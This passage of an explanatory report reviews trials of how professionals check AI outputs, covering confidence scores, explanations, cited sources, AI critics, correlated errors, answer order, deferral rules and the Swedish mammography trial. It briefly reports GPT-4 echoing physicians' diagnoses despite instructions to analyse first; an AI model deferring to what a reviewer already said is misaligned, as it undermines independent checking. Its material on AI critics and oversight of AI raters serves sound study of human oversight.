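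A hospital that wants to display the AI's confidence should therefore check on its own past cases that the AI is wrong noticeably more often when its confidence is low, and that the radiologists are more accurate than the AI on those scans. If the radiologists aren't more accurate, a low score gives them reason to worry but no way to improve the answer.

### An explanation of the AI's reasons

Explanations come as text or as coloured heatmaps over the parts of an image that influenced the AI. Designers hope that a reviewer will notice when the reasons are bad. If a tool diagnoses pneumonia but the heatmap highlights part of the shoulder, the reviewer should become suspicious.

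In a trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, some of which came with predictions from a deliberately biased AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that the biased AI lowered the 457 clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that image explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

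Later experiments have mostly found that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it is right. The most detailed comparison is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which online raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. One group of raters worked unaided, and nine groups saw different parts of this output.

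The main results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant judged about 60% of them correctly, and unaided raters about 69%. When the assistant was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict judged 84% to 86% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, which roughly cancelled out the gains. Raters also relied too much on the verdict when it was shown with only a confidence figure, but showing the verdict alone did no statistically clear harm.

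Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed the AI's output in stages. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence had risen.

The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues is more reassuring, perhaps because its participants could check the evidence themselves. The group shown a written case for the verdict used 39% of the wrong verdicts, the group shown an account of why the AI was uncertain used 32%, and the group shown no explanation used 36%. These differences could be due to chance. But participants without an explanation were much more likely to open all the evidence (83%, against 55% to 57% with one). An explanation can save effort when it summarises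 the evidence faithfully, but when it doesn't, a reviewer who has read less of the evidence is less likely to notice.

### Sources the reviewer can open

A linked source is meant to make checking easier, but it helps only if the reviewer reads it. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, the researchers put two documents one click away on the same screen as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. This placement probably explains much of the difference.

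Showing sources without the AI's conclusion may work best. In the DeepMind experiment, some raters saw only search results and selected quotations, not the assistant's verdict. When that verdict was right, they judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%. Every other display that helped when the verdict was right showed some sign of harm when it was wrong. Search results without the quotations made no clear difference in either case.

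The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and their accuracy without assistance on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. The raters were online workers who started with no special fact-checking skill, so a display that helped them at first may do little for professionals.

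Reviewers may also dislike evidence on its own. In *EviGen* (2026), seven medical students rated the usability of a pack of evidence alone at 30.7 out of 100, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary written explanation and 70.0 for a written account with links to the evidence. People who find a display tiresome may stop reading it, even if it worked well in a paid experiment.

### A worked example from dermatology

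In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how citations affect specialists' decisions. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer along with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and decided whether to change their own answer.

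Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Whether they moved towards CORA's answer depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
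| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating it found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the rest. But no source can truly establish a wrong answer, so in the 23 cases the physicians had probably seen only a passage on the right subject. A guideline can name the right disease and the right drug without showing that the drug is the best choice for the patient.

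The 35% figure comes from 8 of 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so finding the answer convincing may have led them to rate its passages more highly, rather than the other way around. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the point, passages that only match the topic, and no passages. The trial also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, or that only took a second look at the question, so the 12-point gain cannot be attributed to the citations.

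By these counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, a false rejection rate of 10%. The catch rate was 3.2 times the false rejection rate. It would have to be more than 7 times as high for reviewed answers to be more accurate than those of an AI that is right 87.5% of the time. The physicians' final answers were much more accurate than their first answers but less accurate than CORA's. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no physician found the right answer, much as in the ECG study described earlier.

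These physicians may have missed more right answers because they lacked supporting citations than because citations misled them. They rejected 33 right answers for which they saw no supporting citation, and gave up 15 of their own right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A clinic that worried only about misleading citations would overlook the more common error, though it might be right to address them first if the 15 errors they led to were more dangerous.

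Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system should warn when its search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes her answer. None of these suggestions has been tested in a trial of this kind. The second suggestion would need an AI that can tell proof from relevance, which the physicians themselves found difficult.

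### Arguments for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed that decision support should often stop recommending answers. In his "evaluative AI", the professional picks a hypothesis and the system lays out the evidence for and against it. The system might also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. A radiologist deciding whether a spot on a scan is fresh blood or calcium could ask for the evidence for each, and the system would show the spot's density, its shape and its appearance on last year's scan. Miller wants people to rely on evidence and keep control of which possibilities they explore.

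Two papers that tested this approach directly got different results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which it led to more accurate decisions and less overreliance than a recommendation with an explanation, but slightly more underreliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed to think about the problem much as users of ordinary AI advice do.

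Experts had a similar difficulty in the sepsis trial, although it listed options without the arguments that Miller wants. Physicians who saw several options chose the listed treatments more often than unaided colleagues would have, and there was no clear sign that they could tell good lists from poor ones. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

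Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale and no confidence figure. On the questions that the model got wrong, the majority answer of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the list. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time on two of the datasets. Different raters worked with and without the list, and the researchers do not treat the drop as a proven effect of it. Even so, a list of plausible answers from one model may be of little help to a reviewer if they all rest on the same misunderstanding.

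In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers. Debate made no difference in the DeepMind experiment, where raters may have ignored it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped lay judges choose between two statements on unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic aviation. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a three-round debate. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was the false one in half the sessions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

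So hearing the other side seems to help people who start out misinformed, although 57.6% is not far above chance. The experiment provides little evidence about specialists who start with good reasons for their views.

### A second AI as critic

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's output. Organisations like critics because they give the reviewer somewhere to start. A lawyer who learns that the third citation in a memo may not support its claim can check that citation in a minute.

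Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes showing AI-written critiques to human raters, the people whose judgments developers use to train and evaluate models. As models take on harder work, unaided raters will miss more of their faults. The plan also warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

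Jain and colleagues develop the proposal as "rater assistance", which includes pointing out flaws and automating parts of the rating task. They combine it with asking people to rate only the outputs on which the AI rater has low confidence. When several people saw evidence and their majority vote decided each rating, the combination reached 91.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

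AI critics find many errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported that, in an early test at OpenAI, critic models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also flagged some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Litvak (2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30.

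It is much less certain that critiques help professionals catch more errors. The closest test is in *CARE* (2026), where three clinicians checked AI summaries of medical text with and without automatic flags. With flags, their own highlights covered 60.3% of the important sentences missing from the summaries, compared with 50.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They removed or rewrote 56% of the made-up sentences with flags and 47% without. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study, so it gives more support for running a proper trial than for concluding that the flags work.

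Experts can also notice a fault and leave their decision unchanged. In *EduPanel* (2026), a panel of AI agents rated teaching videos, and experts said how much they agreed with each output. They disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of right outputs. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of instances where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Measuring only disagreement would have made the experts' review look better at separating wrong outputs from right ones than their revisions showed it to be.

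False alarms are the main drawback of an AI critic. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 alarms from a critic that checked answers against heart-disease guidelines. Only 284 concerned real hallucinations, and 235 were the critic's mistakes. Most of the rest arose because sources differed or a guideline had changed. The real errors were often small, such as a shifted cut-off value, so a clinician could not tell at a glance which alarms were false. The critic in *To Err Is Human* (2025) was more precise: people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in published AI papers. However, it found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted.

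A critic's alarms become less trustworthy as the first AI improves. Suppose a critic flags 70% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If the first AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 outputs produce 70 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 61% of alarms are true. If it is right 98% of the time, they produce 14 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 22% are true. A reviewer who sees more than three false alarms for every true one may start to dismiss them all.

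### When both AIs make the same mistake

A critic that reports no faults can also mislead the reviewer, because the empty list looks the same whether the critic catches most errors or misses most of them. Suppose the same critic checks an AI that is wrong on 10% of outputs. If the critic misses 30% of the errors, an output it passes has a 3.4% chance of being wrong, so a clean result is useful. If it shares most of the AI's misconceptions and misses 80% of the errors, the chance is 8.6%, hardly better than before the check.

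AI systems from different companies share errors, a problem studied in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Those models were older and may have seen some of the outcomes in training. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made nearly all the errors that a different type of AI judge made confidently.

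A person is a more independent check than a second model, at least before she sees the AI's answer. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60, and between those of people and a model it was 0.41. If two sources are each wrong on 35% of questions, roughly as in that study, a correlation of 0.60 means that the second is wrong on 74% of the questions the first gets wrong. At 0.41 it is wrong on 62% of them, and if the errors were unrelated it would be wrong on 35%.

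Agreement between AIs can persuade people even when it doesn't make the advice more accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* showed participants two AI signals, produced by separate calls to one model. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether the signals agreed or conflicted, but participants followed it more when the signals agreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people conformed most to unanimous panels of AI advisers, and that a single dissenting adviser partly reduced the pressure to conform. On two of its tasks, following the consensus improved accuracy, so conformity is harmful only when the panel is wrong.

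Using several critics helps catch errors that only some of them miss. The systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 planted errors when their results were pooled. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also increase as an organisation adds critics.

A critic is likely to be more independent if it works from information that the first AI lacked. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small sets of functions with one planted bug each. The reviewers found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and on how much the bug involved business-specific rules that general knowledge would not reveal. A reviewer that didn't know the rule might report a plausible problem instead of the real one. In the head-scan example, a critic that has the patient's earlier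 scans is more likely to recognise old calcium than a second model that sees only the image the first one misread. A law firm could give its critic the full judgments and a list of points that the memo must cover, which would also help it notice omissions.

### Matching the display to the check

The best display depends mainly on how the reviewer can check whether the output is right. The matches between displays and ways of checking are inferences from the trials, most of which tested a single task.

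| How the output can be checked | What to show | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Run a test or a proof checker | The result, with what the test covered | Cases that the test leaves out |
| Open a source | The exact passage beside each claim | Passages that match the topic but don't prove the claim |
| Repeat the expert judgment | The bare answer, with a confidence figure if it has proved informative on local cases | Arguments and heatmaps that persuade without giving her anything to verify |
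| No check possible at the time | How often the AI has been right on similar past cases | Case-by-case explanations that make a guess look like knowledge |

A critic works best when the reviewer can check each alarm quickly, as a lawyer can by opening a judgment or an engineer by running a test. If each alarm means rereading a whole scan, the critic needs to be right most of the time. It should also point to a particular passage, line or region, because a general doubt about an output is as hard to check as the output itself.

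Showing arguments for and against an option works better for judgment calls than for questions with one right answer. When a patient has a small bleed, a doctor can use the arguments for surgery and for observation to find out which risks the patient would accept. She still needs the sources to verify factual claims in the arguments, such as the rate of complications.

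## Choosing when the reviewer sees the advice and which cases need review

Once an organisation has chosen what to show reviewers, it must decide when they see it and whether they must review every case. These decisions affect each other because reviewers' time is limited. If radiologists must read each scan before they open the AI's answer, they have less time for other scans.

### Answering before seeing the advice

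In judgment-first order, the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a person at the moment of decision so that she has to think the case through. Hospitals used other forms before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a doctor pauses to reconsider. An AI system can also delay its advice or give it only on request.

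Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these forms on AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

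When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%. Participants without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly from one another.

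Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 56% with immediate advice to 57% with cognitive forcing. Forcing clearly helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so it probably did some harm on the rest. When the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% of the time with forcing, as estimated from the averages. That gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing partly replaced overreliance with underreliance.

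Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. In general, the more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, so staff who are allowed to choose their favourite display may pick the one that helps them catch the fewest errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing. On a stricter measure that also required choosing the best substitute, their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Other participants' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

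### Trials of AI as a first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing physicians AI advice before and after they gave their own answers. The 70 US physicians used a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration, and each had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave their answers to GPT-4, read its analysis and could revise their answers.

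Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before making their own assessment. Those who made their own assessment first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The adjusted difference between the two orders was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

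The judgment-first order may have done less well because GPT-4 tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses when it answered second. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, it did so even though it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering what the physician had written. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should therefore give the AI only the case and hide its answer until the reviewer has recorded her own.

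Some breast screening studies already work like this. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

Other evidence on order is mixed. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged first caught fewer errors once the AI had failed completely. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely changed a correct first answer after seeing AI advice.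 They listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it, but GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%, so they were rejecting or overlooking a lot of good advice.

### Whether judging first is worth the time

In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds when physicians saw the AI's advice first and 688 seconds when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions to judge the case before seeing the advice, the average for seeing it second rose to 723 seconds. That is 92 seconds more per case than with the advice first, or about 26 hours over 1,000 cases.

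The trials give little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy in return for judging first. But it produces the record of first answers that an organisation needs to measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. It also gives professionals regular practice at working unaided, although none of the trials lasted long enough to show whether this preserves their skills.

The time lost by recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice depends on what the professional would otherwise do. A radiologist who is going to read the whole scan anyway loses only the seconds it takes to enter a finding, but a lawyer who must research a question herself before opening an AI-drafted memo loses most of the time the AI was meant to save. She could instead spend a few minutes writing down the issues she expects the memo to cover and her likely answer, then compare the draft with her notes. Nobody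 seems to have tested whether this shorter version works.

Some settings have no natural point at which to ask the expert for a first answer. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a tool that listened to simulated consultations and continually updated an on-screen list of possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time with the tool and 62.3% without it, and consultations with the tool took 10.7% longer. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small. A clinic could hold back the list until the doctor has finished taking the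 patient's history, but she would then lose any prompts for questions she forgot to ask.

### Setting a deferral rule

An organisation can have professionals review every output, or use a deferral rule to decide which ones they review. The rule assigns each case to the AI alone, a person alone or a person who sees the AI's advice, usually based on the AI's confidence.

To set one, a hospital could take past scans whose diagnoses it has since established, group them by the AI's confidence, and count the errors that each arrangement makes in each group. Suppose 1,000 scans gave these results:

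| AI confidence | Scans | Errors by the AI alone | Errors by radiologists alone | Errors by radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Low | 200 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| All scans | 1,000 | 96 | 72 | 72 |

The hospital would make the fewest errors if it left the high-confidence scans to the AI, showed radiologists the advice on the medium ones and hid it on the low ones. That gives 6 + 14 + 30 = 50 errors, compared with 72 if radiologists read everything. Radiologists would also read only 400 scans. The hospital should test the rule on fresh scans, because picking the best result in each row makes the total look better than it will be in practice.

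Time can be included in the same comparison. If an error costs *L* and a professional's time costs *k* per case, the best arrangement for each group is the one with the lowest value of:

(error rate × *L*) + *k*

where *k* is zero if the AI decides alone. In the medium group, radiologists with AI make 3 fewer errors per 100 scans than the AI does. If each reading costs 10 dollars, their work pays for itself only if an error costs more than 10 / 0.03, or about 333 dollars.

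The columns for people are the hardest to fill in, but the hospital can't skip them and just follow whichever of the radiologist and the AI is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two sets of probabilities will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The only exception is a rule that in effect always follows the same source.

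For example, suppose a calibrated AI is 90% confident on each of 100 scans and is wrong on 10 of them. The radiologist disagrees with it on 12. If all 10 errors are among those 12, she is right in 83% of the disagreements, and if only 2 are, she is right in 17%. The AI's calibration is the same in both situations, so the hospital has to check past disagreements to find out which applies. The theorem allows one side to take over cases where the answer is obvious, but high confidence alone doesn't make a case obvious in this sense.

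### Assigning cases to the radiologist or the AI

The best evidence on deferral comes from a radiology experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI had only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists.

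Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their accuracy. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Thirty-five of the radiologists always read each X-ray unaided before seeing the AI's prediction for it, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis.

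Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. The model that best fits their answers works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an abnormality is present:

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

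Here the AI's evidence means how strongly its prediction, on its own, would favour an abnormality. The radiologist should instead count only what the prediction adds to her own reading, and give that full weight.

Suppose she puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction on its own favours an abnormality by 3 to 1. If the AI has only picked up the faint shadow she already considered, she should stay at 20%, but the model predicts that she will go up to 28%. If the AI has instead found something new that counts 20 to 1 against an abnormality, she should drop to about 1%, but the model predicts that she will only drop to 12%. She therefore counts some evidence twice and gives too little weight to new evidence. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have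 lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide X-rays that might show cloudy areas in the lungs between the AI and radiologists, counting a radiologist's time at 10 dollars a case. If a missed abnormality cost less than 100 dollars, the best assignment left nearly all the X-rays to the AI. However high that cost was, radiologists were needed for only about half of the cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction. The assignment that minimised harm from errors was better than having radiologists read every X-ray, and it saved 4.90 dollars of their time per case.

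These results apply to radiologists who combine evidence badly. If they combined it correctly, the hospital should show them the AI's predictions far more often, so training could change the best rule. The calculation considers one abnormality at a time. It also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment even if they knew that the AI had handled the easy cases. The AI dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably handle a larger share of cases.

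An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

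The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed a way to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In his scheme, reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI reads the cases where it is confident, and clinicians handle the others and see its advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians therefore have to form a view first, but those who are confident and wrong never see the advice that might have corrected them.

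### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

Hospitals already have designs that let AI decide some cases alone. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, analyse the EU rules for a system that sorts prostate MRI scans. If the system is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Every other scan goes to a radiologist. They cite an estimate that filtering out straightforward scans this way would cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

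Nobody reviews the filtered scans one by one, so oversight has to mean monitoring the whole system. The hospital must assign competent overseers and report risks and serious incidents, and the manufacturer must keep collecting data on the system's performance. Shojaei and colleagues found that guidance on human oversight and on updates to such systems is still limited. A hospital should therefore get legal advice before it removes people from individual decisions, even if its own data support doing so.

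### The Swedish mammography trial

In the largest test of routing by AI, a radiologist still read every case. Breast screening programmes in many countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

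In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and the rest were diagnosed between screenings. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity). Cancers diagnosed between screenings occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the trial shows that AI support was not much worse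 on this measure, but it does not show that it was better.

Interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload, most of which follows from the routing rule. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. The other 10% went to two, so 100 mammograms needed about 90 + (10 × 2) = 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%.

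This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement in a real screening programme. The trial introduced two changes together, sending high-risk mammograms to two readers and helping radiologists see suspicious areas, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The trial also didn't test letting the AI clear women without a radiologist, but ScreenTrustCAD provides some evidence on that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone in ScreenTrustCAD detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's standard for being no worse.

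### When a deferral rule stops working

A deferral rule is safe only while the AI is as accurate at each confidence level as it was when the hospital set the rule. If a new scanner raised the head-scan tool's error rate on high-confidence scans from 1% to 7%, and nothing else changed, the tool would make 42 errors instead of 6 on the 600 scans that nobody reads. Total errors would rise from 50 to 86, more than the 72 that radiologists would make if they read every scan. The review records would still look normal, because all the extra errors would be in scans that no radiologist reviewed.

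The same thing can happen if only the mix of patients changes. Suppose the tool is wrong on 20% of its high-confidence scans from patients with previous brain surgery and on 0.6% of the others. If 2% of high-confidence scans come from these patients, the tool is wrong on about 1% of high-confidence scans overall. If the hospital opens a neurosurgery unit and the share rises to 20%, the tool is wrong on about 4.5%.

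Software updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. If a programme kept the same routing rule, this update would help by sending more of these cancers to two readers, but another update might send fewer. Both versions gave the highest score to only about 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings, so the rule would have sent the rest to a single reader.

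To detect such changes, radiologists need to read a random sample of the scans that the rule normally leaves to the AI, preferably without seeing its answer. The sample must be fairly large. If the error rate has risen from 1% to 7%, a sample of 30 scans has an 11% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 200 would contain about 14 errors instead of the usual 2, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

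### Spending ten hours on 1,000 outputs

Suppose a professional has ten hours to review 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong. She could spend 36 seconds on every output, or three minutes on each of the 200 that the AI is least certain about. Assume she catches 30% of errors at the faster pace and 70% at the slower one, and that 30 of the 50 errors are among the 200.

| | Read all 1,000 | Read the 200 least certain |
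|---|---|---|
| Time per output | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Errors among the outputs she reads | 50 | 30 |
| Errors she catches | 15 | 21 |
| Errors she reads but misses | 35 | 9 |
| Errors nobody looks at | 0 | 20 |

With routing, she catches six more errors, but 20 go through without her seeing them. The gain depends on how well the AI's confidence figures identify errors. She will catch more than 15 only if the 200 outputs contain at least 22 of the 50 errors. If the confidence figures were unrelated to the errors, the 200 would contain only about 10, and she would catch 7.

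Routing also means the reviewer makes fewer correct outputs wrong. If she wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs she reads, she adds 19 errors by reading everything, more than the 15 she removes. She adds about 3 if she reads only the 200 routed to her.

The comparison changes if the AI's confident mistakes are more dangerous than its uncertain ones. When she reads everything, she catches 9 errors in the uncertain group and 6 in the confident group. When she reads only the 200, she catches 21 in the uncertain group and none in the confident group. Reading everything therefore prevents more harm if errors in the confident group are on average more than twice as serious, not counting any right answers she changes to wrong ones. A firm could reduce this risk by having a person review some kinds of output, such as memos on which a client's largest claim depends, however confident the AI is.

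She could also spend one of the ten hours checking 20 outputs chosen at random from the other 800. With 20 errors in those 800, she would usually find none, so the hour would do little to reduce errors in the current batch. After ten batches, she would have checked 200 of these outputs and probably found three or four errors. Ten or more would give the firm good reason to think that the AI's confidence had become a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

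## Reviewing work that an AI agent did in many steps

The user of an agent usually reviews a finished analysis, program or report, and the choices that settled the result lie inside it.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to use its records to find out whether the head-scan tool has reduced missed bleeds. The agent must decide whether to count every missed bleed or only those that needed treatment. It must also decide whether to compare this year's figures with last year's or with those of a similar hospital that doesn't use the tool. Both are judgment calls, and nothing the hospital learns later will show which choice was right. A reviewer could rerun the code and find no mistakes, even if other choices would have reversed the conclusion.

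Reviewers also have far more to read when an agent works in many steps than when an AI makes a single recommendation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and produced 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four instructions, so reading all the output would take roughly 40 minutes (9,600 words at 240 words a minute). Mistakes can also build up over that many steps. If an agent gets each of 40 steps right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, about 67% of its sessions will be free of mistakes (0.99^40).

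Delegating more work to an agent can make the result harder to judge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a major US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, accepting that they would get less done.

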